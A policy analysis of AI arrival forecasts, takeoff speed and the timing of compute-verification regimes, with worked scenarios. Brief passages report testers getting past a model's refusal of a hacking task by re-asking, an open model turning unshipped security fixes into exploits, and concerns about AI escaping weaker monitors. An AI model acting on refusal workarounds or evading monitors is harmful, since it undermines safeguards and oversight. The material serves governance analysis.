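A government's verification regime has to be ready before the earliest event it counts as dangerous, because of the problem with proving deletion described earlier. Outsiders may also learn of a dangerous model late. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that between July and October 2026 Anthropic had finished training three models that it had not released. A government that judged the danger by products on sale would have been several months behind.

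The median forecast is a poor deadline for a verification regime. A regime that is ready exactly on the median arrival date has a one in two chance of coming too late. Governments that want better odds have to aim for an earlier date, when dangerous AI is still unlikely to have arrived.

### The forecasts and their conditions

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete and the rapid adoption of coding agents. In August, the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines, after three extrapolation methods produced similar dates.

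The November update was much larger. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had earlier given a superhuman researcher only a 50 per cent chance before 2029. The new forecast for superhuman researchers is earlier than the April medians for superhuman coders, which makes little sense unless the April medians are out of date.

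OpenAI is working towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October that he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. His estimate moved from five to ten years away in December 2025 to around 2030 in May, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments take the technology more seriously.

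Other forecasts are much later. In July, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The latest date comes from a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May, the panel's median forecast was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

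| Source | Event | Date | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Forecast if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 | The same |
| OpenAI, through The Indian Express | AI researcher that advances deep learning and alignment | March 2028 | Company's target |
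| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Two people's medians |
| Hassabis, through Tom's Guide | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Personal estimate |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Pooled public forecast |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 | Median if it arrives before 2100 |

Three of the rows are about general AI, but the definitions differ. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several and describes the institute's as AI that beats a professional in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human. Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human mental abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes the test he suggests, which is to train a system only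 on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. AI could automate most AI research without meeting either definition, so a panel member who expects AGI in 2050 could consistently expect dangerous AI much sooner. Lee also discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody will be able to score that prediction.

Forecasts are also based on different conditions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, its members were inconsistent, and some already made this assumption even though their published notes implied that they allowed for slowdowns. The technically feasible date is the right one for deciding when a verification regime must be ready, because governments cannot count on developers to slow down voluntarily. If developers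 do slow down, that date will be too early as a prediction.

Recent forecasting records favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that developments the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. If that pattern held over longer periods, OpenAI would reach its target between March 2028 and late 2030. But 18 months of unusually fast progress is a short test, and it is weak evidence about whether progress will continue at that pace into the 2030s.

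### Evidence on the pace of research

Until this autumn, the most widely used evidence was METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 figures, estimates that the time horizon is growing about 10x a year, compared with about 3x a year before 2024. The post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) uses a sizeable share of computing budgets and cannot keep expanding as quickly.

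The best models have since outgrown METR's current tasks, which METR said in May cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In April, Kokotajlo required an automated coder to have a horizon of one year at 80 per cent reliability, having just lowered the requirement from three years because a new model impressed him. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so forecasters who use the trend have to extrapolate about seven doublings beyond what anyone can currently measure reliably, to a requirement that is itself uncertain.

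Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that at the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50 per cent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90 per cent horizon of only hours or days. AI research includes plenty of work that is hard to check, so these results may be a better guide to AIs' coding ability than to their research ability.

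In August, the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. If U is the uplift today, the simple version of the method assumes that U − 1 doubles every d months. The time until uplift reaches a required level U* is then

t = d × log<sub>2</sub>((U* − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x, which put the automated coder 21 months away, in about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which he derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date is November 2027. Lowering current uplift to 1.04x, which he treats as roughly the lower bound, delays the automated coder only to around spring 2030. The method therefore depends heavily on the doubling continuing, and the evidence for that comes mostly from employees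 rating themselves.

METR (2026) had criticised such ratings in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, finding that the staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and wording, and partly because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic's figures on automated work have a similar weakness, because the company used its own models to make the ratings. It said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

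The best evidence so far comes from an outside organisation, METR, whose staff interviewed Anthropic employees and reviewed internal records between August and October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. They saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

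This was a sharp change from Anthropic's earlier statements. In the system card for its Mythos model, Anthropic had described the overall speed-up as "well short of" double. In July, METR (2026) published a note with a guess that a doubling could come within a year or so. In August, Anthropic still said publicly that the speed-up was less than double. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below double in the private version of the same report and called a higher figure plausible. So the earlier findings of no doubling were partly the result of Anthropic rounding down.

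There are still good reasons to be cautious about the evidence that AI progress is accelerating. The main measurement is an index that combines scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

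Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up research but said it is hard to know by how much, and he noted METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions on its own.

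There is less independent evidence about the other companies. In a personal blog post, *2027*, therandomarchivist reports that OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases.

Lifland and colleagues relied on METR's report more than on anything else. They estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive August model had given that less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. Extrapolating from there, their methods predicted a superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic and several use the same estimate of acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned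 that their modelling might contain errors. Lifland's own median moved from about 2030 to 2027, mostly because of one report, and it could move back if a second investigation found a speed-up nearer 1.3x.

Mowshowitz broadly accepts the shift but thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

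### Why an early arrival can bring an early closing

If AI arrives early because it is speeding up AI research, that research also reduces the compute needed for training, which moves the closing date, C, earlier too.

Cotra's reasoning shows how large this effect could be. A model's capability depends on effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose training compute grows by a factor h each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor g. Effective compute then grows by g × h. If progress becomes p times as fast and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth, and the new yearly gain in efficiency is

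g<sub>new</sub> = (g × h)<sup>p</sup> / h.

If h is 5x, the earlier figure for the largest training runs, and g is 6x, a doubled pace (p = 2) would raise the efficiency gain to 180x a year. That is 2.9 times as fast on a log scale, consistent with Cotra's estimate of about 2.5 to 3.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the window closes once a dangerous training run needs a tenth of its original compute. The rows use no speed-up, METR's central estimate, and the two ends of METR's range.

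| Pace of progress | Yearly gain if it was 3x | Months until the window closes | Yearly gain if it was 6x | Months until the window closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3x | 25 | 6x | 15 |
| 1.3 times as fast | 7x | 14 | 17x | 10 |
| Twice as fast | 45x | 7 | 180x | 5 |
| 3 times as fast | 675x | 4 | 5,400x | 3 |

The rate in the last row seems hard to sustain. Cotra notes that each new improvement takes more work to find, so AI has to keep adding research labour just to hold progress at its new speed. She estimates that researchers at Anthropic may already need to be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. In informal polls, staff who use the company's best internal model claim to work 12 times as fast.

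A cheat would also need the new methods to benefit from these rates. Anthropic's secrecy delays their spread, and a verified halt should stop most of the AI-run research that produces the improvements. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built soon, and perhaps the weights. A state that stole both before an agreement began could continue the research in secret, limited mainly by the number of chips it had hidden.

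An early arrival also leaves inspectors a smaller margin to begin with, because the largest training runs will have had fewer years to grow.

AI could also speed up chipmaking, though more slowly, because people still have to build the factories and machines. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out the automation of chip research, but Lifland and Halstead both expect it to matter and shortened their takeoff forecasts partly for that reason. The project also estimates that the best Chinese models are only about seven months behind the American ones, so Chinese engineers might get similar help soon after American engineers do. For example, if AI halved the time that Chinese chipmaking still needs from the start of 2028, the middle closing date would move from about 2035 to mid-2031.

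The window might also be too short if dangerous AI arrives late. Forethought expects that if AI research becomes fully automated later, further progress is more likely to come from making more chips. It also thinks China may be better than the United States at expanding production quickly. In that case, chipmaking would already have spread by the time dangerous AI arrived.

### Early, middle and late arrival dates

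The dates below are for fully automated AI research, which this section treats as the dangerous event, and they assume that no agreement has slowed development beforehand. Mowshowitz sensibly asks that any plan work if the crucial events come in 2027 and have a fallback if they don't.

| Case | Arrival date | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Early | End of 2027 | The doubling at Anthropic is real and continues, and AI learns to choose research directions as well as to write code. |
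| Middle | 2030 | The true speed-up is nearer 1.3x, or research judgement improves more slowly than coding. |
| Late | 2040 | The acceleration fades, and AI research needs discoveries that current methods do not provide. |

The early date deserves more weight than it did a few months ago, but much of the evidence for this is redacted and comes from one company. The middle date matches Lifland's median before November and the latest date that Todd's rule gives for OpenAI's target. The late date falls between the Metaculus forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute's median. Using 2050 instead would change little, because the window stays open until 2040 or later only under the most favourable assumptions about chipmaking.

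Governments would have to reach an agreement almost immediately for even the quickest form of verification to be ready by the early date. If declaring, finding and registering the chips takes a year, as in the earlier illustration, they would have to sign by the end of 2026 for inspectors to be ready by the end of 2027.

A voluntary slowdown could give them more time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one in September, and according to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A one-year slowdown would delay A by about a year. It would help meet the readiness condition only if the United States and China used that year to negotiate and start registering chips.

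## How takeoff speed changes the danger period and the number of developers

A regime that is ready when dangerous AI arrives still has to work throughout the danger period, D. Takeoff speed largely determines how long that period lasts. It also affects how many developers inspectors have to watch, because a slow takeoff gives followers more time to build dangerous AI.

A slow takeoff could be the worst case for compute verification, but that depends largely on why it is slow. Dozens of medium-sized developers could reach the dangerous level over several years while chipmaking spreads, and the verification window could close before the danger has passed.

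### What drives a takeoff

People mean different things by "fast" and "slow" takeoff. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. By these definitions, a takeoff of several years would be moderate rather than slow.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, so even a slow takeoff would be a huge upheaval. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks weaker AI systems will already have transformed the world before the most powerful ones exist.

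Takeoff speed depends on which parts of AI development AI can improve. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives the full argument. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, which make the next systems better at finding algorithms. This needs no new equipment, so one round could take weeks. In the chip-design loop, AI systems design better chips, but factories have to make them before anyone benefits. In the chip-production loop, AI helps build more factories and machines, and each round probably takes years.

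Each loop changes the inspectors' job. Better software and better chips both make a dangerous cluster easier to hide, as explained earlier. Higher chip production gives inspectors more to count, but large new factories and data centres are hard to hide.

Whether the software loop speeds up or slows down depends on how hard each improvement is to find. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, and that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

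2<sup>(1 − r)/r</sup>

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, and if r is below 1 they slow down.

Small differences in r greatly change how long algorithmic progress takes. Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. If the first doubling takes four months, all ten take 23 months when r is 1.25, 40 months when r is 1, and more than eight years when r is 0.8. The model probably overstates how strong the loop is, because researchers also need chips for experiments. Nobody can say with confidence whether the true value of r is above or below 1.

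Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, models better algorithms and more compute together. Davidson's best guess was that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do a fifth of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. In the median simulation, the effective compute of the largest training run grew by that much in three years.

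Recent growth rates give a similar answer without any acceleration. If training compute grew 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, the 10,000-fold increase would take 3.4 years. If the chip supply stopped growing and efficiency kept improving 3x a year, it would take 8.4 years.

Davidson's three years start when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work. Such AI may not be dangerous enough to need verified limits, so the three years are not an estimate of D. But if AI research becomes fully automated during that period, less than three years remain in the median simulation before AI can do everything.

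### Which developers would arrive in time to matter

The argument that a slow takeoff closes the window depends on the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, in which smaller developers gradually reproduce what the leader has done. They warn that this complicates oversight and could make it hard to prevent all harmful use.

A developer's lag is the time between the arrival date, A, when the leader can first build dangerous AI, and the date when that developer can do the same. Governments need to worry only about the developers whose lag is shorter than the danger period, because by the time the rest catch up, other means will have brought the danger under control.

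If every developer has the same methods and uses a constant amount of compute, the efficiency formula gives the lag directly.

| Developer's compute as a share of the leader's | Lag at 3x a year | Lag at 6x a year | Counts in a one-year danger period? | Counts in a six-year danger period? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | Yes | Yes |
| 1/10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | No | Yes |
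| 1/100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | No | Yes |
| 1/1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | No | Only at 6x |

A developer needs at least 1/g<sup>D</sup> of the leader's compute to reach the dangerous level within a danger period of D years. At 3x a year, that is a third for a one-year danger period and 1/729 for a six-year one. Suppose, for illustration, that the second-largest developer has half the leader's compute, the third-largest has a third, and so on. Three developers, including the leader, would then reach the dangerous level within one year, 81 within four years and 729 within six. There may not be 729 organisations that want to train such models, but the number of developers reaching that level would still grow much faster than D.

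Followers that increase their spending would catch up sooner. If a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute increased it 5x a year, the recent growth rate of the largest training runs, it would catch up in 1.7 years if algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, or 1.4 years if it improved 6x a year.

A large number of developers does not close the window by itself, however, because the first followers would be easy to find. In the earlier example, the first dangerous model needed 100,000 H100-equivalents and satellites could find clusters of 10,000, so a developer with more than a tenth of the leader's compute would be visible. Inspecting many developers would cost more, and their governments might take longer to agree on terms, but chip tracking would still work.

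Smaller developers are the problem because they can fall below the detection limit. With constant compute, the first such developers would reach the dangerous level after 2.1 years if compute needs fall 3x a year, or 1.3 years if they fall 6x, which is when the window closes in the earlier calculation. Developers in a country that stays out of the agreement are a problem at any size. A follower matters much less if its government has joined and inspectors already monitor its chips.

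### How far behind the followers are now

Measured lags are much shorter than the ones in the table. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests to find the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

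Four months is probably too low. Requiring the open model to score higher than the closed model it was catching up with raised the average to six months. The gap in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. It adds that leading companies do not always release their best models.

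Several later measurements of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of about seven months in September for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October for hacking ability.

In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

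Other comparisons focus on China, which makes many of the leading open models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, many tests | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
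| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | All Chinese models, many tests | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a very different picture. Business Today (2026) quotes its finding that the performance gap between the United States and China has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. But a small difference in scores can still represent months of work, and whether a developer counts depends on its lag in months.

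All the average lags in the table are shorter than a year. If they also held for dangerous AI, the leading open-weight and Chinese developers would catch up even within a one-year danger period, adding to the number of developers. Only a danger period of a few months would end before they caught up.

Compute alone predicts these lags poorly. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months after GPT-5's release, though Epoch AI estimates that it used less than a tenth of the training compute. The efficiency formula would have predicted a lag of 2.2 years at 3x a year and 1.4 years at 6x. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, but that figure would have to be nearly five times too high for the lag to fit even the 6x rate.

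Distillation, described earlier, probably explains part of the difference. If the leader kept a dangerous model inside the company, followers would have less to copy, and their lags would probably move partway towards the figures in the first table. A thief who took the weights would have no lag.

When the leading developer accelerates, it also pulls further ahead. Suppose a follower is seven months behind, and AI then doubles the leader's pace for a year while the follower's pace stays the same. The leader makes two years' progress in that year, so the follower now needs 19 months at its own pace to reach the leader's position. A fast takeoff may therefore both shorten the danger period and lengthen the lags, leaving very few developers close enough to the leader to matter. Similarly, UK AISI could not say whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed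 models made in April. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated Moonshot AI's newest model significantly below the best closed models.

Open-weight developers deserve the most attention, whatever their number. Once one of them publishes a dangerous model, anyone with enough chips can run it. AISI stresses that nobody can reverse such a release, because people can keep copies on private machines and remove the safeguards. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got around the refusal by asking again. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, which Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

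Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier AI within a year or less. If dangerous abilities followed that pattern, tracking only data-centre chips would not suffice for a danger period longer than a year. Inspectors cannot realistically register every gaming computer, so an agreement would also have to stop developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models. Chip tracking does little to enforce that rule, except by preventing anyone from training such models.

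### When a slow takeoff helps

A slow takeoff also gives governments time, which is what verification currently lacks most. Forethought thinks the extra time is most useful for problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming, above all catastrophic risks. Inspecting a dangerous technology seems to be such a problem, although rival governments may still disagree about who should inspect whom.

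Whether the readiness condition is met depends partly on when progress is slow. If weaker AI transforms the economy first, as Christiano expects, governments would have years of evidence before dangerous AI arrived, and R could come earlier. If progress is fast until AI research is automated and slows only afterwards, the warning comes too late to meet the condition, though inspectors would have longer to limit the damage.

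Leading developers could still shorten the danger period if they used the time after arrival to apply their best models to defence, for instance to detect cyberattacks, as Pilz and colleagues suggest. Even if followers' models became equally good, the leaders could run more copies. This will not work for every danger. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed.

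How well the window holds up also depends on whether progress comes from software or from chips. Suppose inspected developers continue under safety rules, and the danger ends once their most advanced systems can protect everyone from weaker ones. Let X be the factor by which the leaders' effective compute must grow after the arrival date to reach that point. If their training compute grows by a factor h each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor g, the danger period lasts

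D = ln X / ln(g × h).

Let M be the factor by which the first dangerous training run exceeds the largest cluster that could escape detection. A cheat with a hidden cluster of that size can't buy more chips without attracting attention, so only better algorithms help it. It reaches the dangerous level after

ln M / ln g

years, and the window closes then. The table uses M = 10, as in the earlier example, and X = 100, which is an arbitrary figure.

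| Source of progress | Yearly gain from software (g) | Yearly growth in compute (h) | Danger period | Window stays open | Long enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, slow | 2x | None | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | No |
| Software alone, fast | 36x | None | 1.3 years | 0.6 years | No |
| Software and chips | 3x | 5x | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | Yes |
| Mostly chips | 1.5x | 5x | 2.3 years | 5.7 years | Yes |

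When all progress comes from software, its speed doesn't change the result, because faster progress ends the danger and closes the window sooner in the same proportion. Compute growth does change the result, because it helps the inspected developers but not the hidden one. In the last row, the dangerous cluster is still large enough for satellites to find when the danger ends.

A slow takeoff that depends on building chips therefore favors verification, provided that inspectors can track the new chips. It works against verification if the new factories are in a country that refuses inspection, which is a real possibility because China may have an advantage in expanding production.

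The calculation also assumes that AI progress ends the danger. If ending it instead requires work that takes a fixed amount of time, such as replacing vulnerable software in hospitals and power stations, faster algorithms shorten the verification window but not the danger period, so fast software progress is clearly worse for verification. The same problem arises under an agreement that halts development, because the danger period then lasts until governments find a safe way forward, however fast takeoff would have been.

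### When a fast takeoff outruns the inspectors

In a fast takeoff, few developers reach the dangerous level before the danger ends, and all of them have large clusters. Chipmaking also has little time to spread. A regime could satisfy both date conditions and still fail, because inspectors may not have time to notice a breach, convince their governments and stop it before the cheater achieves its goal.

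A cheat with enough chips might need very little time. A million H100-equivalents could finish the earlier example's 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run in a little over two days if the work divided perfectly among them, though in practice it would not. A state that kept that many chips in declared data centres could expel the inspectors and finish a forbidden training run before other governments had agreed on a response. Nuclear inspectors worry about the same risk and call the time a state would need to finish its breakout time. Good chip records would make it clear who had broken the agreement and where, but would not lengthen the breakout time.

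A software-driven takeoff also gives outsiders less to observe, because the developer keeps running the same chips in the same buildings. In the version of the earlier model in which ten doublings took 23 months, the algorithms become about 3x as efficient in the first six months and about 17x as efficient in the last six. If governments needed six months to act after the first warning, the delay would hurt them much more at the end of the takeoff than at the beginning.

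According to Forethought, the most feasible defences against an AI system that escapes control use weaker, trusted models to watch stronger ones and protect critical systems from them, and these defences become less effective if capabilities rise quickly. Forethought's 2027 scenario also leaves little time to put controlled AI systems to work before superintelligence arrives, and increases the risk that one government or laboratory gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can stop it.

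Nobody has tested how long detection and response would take, because no such regime exists. Governments could shorten the response by agreeing on it in advance, for example by giving inspectors standing authority to cut the power. They could also lengthen the breakout time with the wiring restrictions that Scher and Thiergart propose, since a cheat would have to rewire the data centre before starting a large training run. Limits on the number of chips at one site would help for the same reason. In a fast takeoff, such measures are worth more than a few extra years of concentrated chipmaking.

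Takeoff speed matters even while everyone is obeying a halt. If a breach would lead to far more capable AI within months, each government has more to gain from cheating first and more to fear from a rival that does. Inspectors would then need to continuously assure each government that the others are complying, and a yearly inspection would be close to useless.

### Why late arrival tends to bring a slow takeoff

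Forethought expects late arrival to go with slow takeoff, partly because AI will probably automate the fastest feedback loops first, and partly because if research is difficult, progress would be slower both before and after automation.

If AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, the software loop could run at full speed on algorithms that still have much room for improvement. Forethought expects slower progress if full automation comes in 2035, and slower still if it comes in 2045, in which case the world might have substantial amounts of human-level AI labour for much of the takeoff.

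In the model above, more difficult research means a lower r, which stretches out the doublings that come after automation.

Economic growth supports the connection for early timelines. If world output starts doubling every year from 2030, a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would require growth of about 19 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030. Current growth is far below that. If AI powerful enough to double the economy in a year arrives by 2030, its takeoff will almost certainly be fast by this definition.

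The connection between a long wait and a gradual takeoff is weaker if dangerous AI arrives late because researchers lacked one crucial idea. By the time somebody had the idea, the world might have many more chips than today, and automated AI researchers could run on them immediately. The takeoff would then be fast. The late case in the previous section rests on missing discoveries, so governments should not assume that a late takeoff will be gradual.

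Where the connection does hold, late arrival and slow takeoff both delay the end of the danger period. Suppose the danger period would last one year if dangerous AI arrived in 2028, and six months longer for each year of delay. Each year of delay then makes the danger period end 18 months later. If the spread of chipmaking closes the window in 2035, the middle date from the earlier section, dangerous AI must arrive by 2032 for the danger period, which would then last three years, to end in time. If the danger period were fixed at one year, dangerous AI could arrive as late as 2034.

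If algorithms improve more slowly because better ones are hard to find, that offsets some of this, since a hidden cluster also takes longer to become dangerous. But the spread of chipmaking would not slow down with it, and the extra years would let more developers catch up. If compute needs fall 3x a year, a developer needs a third of the leader's compute to count when the danger period lasts one year, but only a twenty-seventh when it lasts three.

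## Six scenarios worked through with numbers

Most combinations of the dates discussed so far fail the four-date test, but for different reasons, which determine what a government could do about the failure. The six cases below combine three arrival dates (2028, 2033 and 2045) with two danger periods (one year and six years). In all six, inspectors are ready in 2029, mechanisms built into chips are ready in 2034, and the window closes in 2036.

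All these inputs are illustrative round numbers within or close to the ranges in the earlier sections. The on-chip date, for instance, is near the late end of the range that follows from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Each date means the start of that year.

### Results with a closing date of 2036

| Arrival | Danger period | End | Inspections, ready 2029 | Dangerous years covered | On-chip methods, ready 2034 | Dangerous years covered |
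|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 year | 2029 | Fail: ready a year late | 0 of 1 | Fail: ready six years late | 0 of 1 |
| 2028 | 6 years | 2034 | Fail: ready a year late | 5 of 6 | Fail: ready six years late | 0 of 6 |
| 2033 | 1 year | 2034 | Pass, with two years to spare | 1 of 1 | Fail: ready a year late | 0 of 1 |
| 2033 | 6 years | 2039 | Fail: closes three years early | 3 of 6 | Fail: ready a year late, closes three years early | 2 of 6 |
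| 2045 | 1 year | 2046 | Fail: closes ten years early | 0 of 1 | Fail: closes ten years early | 0 of 1 |
| 2045 | 6 years | 2051 | Fail: closes 15 years early | 0 of 6 | Fail: closes 15 years early | 0 of 6 |

With inspections, only the 2033 arrival with a one-year danger period passes. Both 2028 cases fail because the inspectors start a year late. If the danger lasts one year, it ends the day they start. If it lasts six, they can cover the remaining five years, 2029 to 2034, but that coverage is less useful because a copy of a model trained in the uncovered year could still be running on a small cluster.

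In the 2033 case with a six-year danger period, verification fails late instead of early. Inspectors are in place from the beginning but lose track of compute in 2036, with three years of danger left. A government that meant to cheat could wait for that date, but everyone else would also see it coming and would have three years of working verification in which to tighten the regime. A late gap seems easier to repair than a dangerous model that is already loose.

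If dangerous AI arrives in 2045, the window has been shut for nine years, and the length of the danger period makes no difference.

On-chip methods fail all six cases. They are ready only two years before the window closes, so they can cover a one-year danger period that starts in 2034 or at the start of 2035, but not a six-year one. To cover six years, the methods would have to work by 2030 or the window would have to stay open until 2040.

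On-chip methods can still be useful, because governments can combine them with inspections. Inspectors could start in 2029 and hand part of the work to on-chip methods after 2034. The chips' own records might then keep verification going past 2036, and in the 2033 case with six dangerous years, a three-year extension would be enough to pass. But they help only with chips that have the mechanism and whose location inspectors know, so they would do little about a hidden factory or an old, unregistered stock of chips.

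### Earlier and later closing dates

Based on the spread of chipmaking alone, the three estimated closing dates for the verification window were about 2030, 2035, and 2040 or later. The table adds the two much later dates that the 2045 cases would need.

| Closing date | Cases that pass with inspections | Cases that pass with on-chip methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | None |
| 2035 | 2033 with one year | None |
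| 2036 | 2033 with one year | None |
| 2040 | 2033 with one year or six | None |
| 2046 | 2033 with one year or six, 2045 with one year | 2045 with one year |
| 2051 | All 2033 and 2045 cases | Both 2045 cases |

No closing date, however late, rescues an arrival in 2028. On-chip methods have the same trouble with 2033, which they miss by a year.

Falling compute needs close the window later if arrival is later. In the earlier example with a tenfold margin, the window closes 2.1 years after arrival if compute needs fall 3x a year and 1.3 years after arrival if they fall 6x. The actual closing date is the one set by falling compute needs or the one set by chipmaking, whichever comes first.

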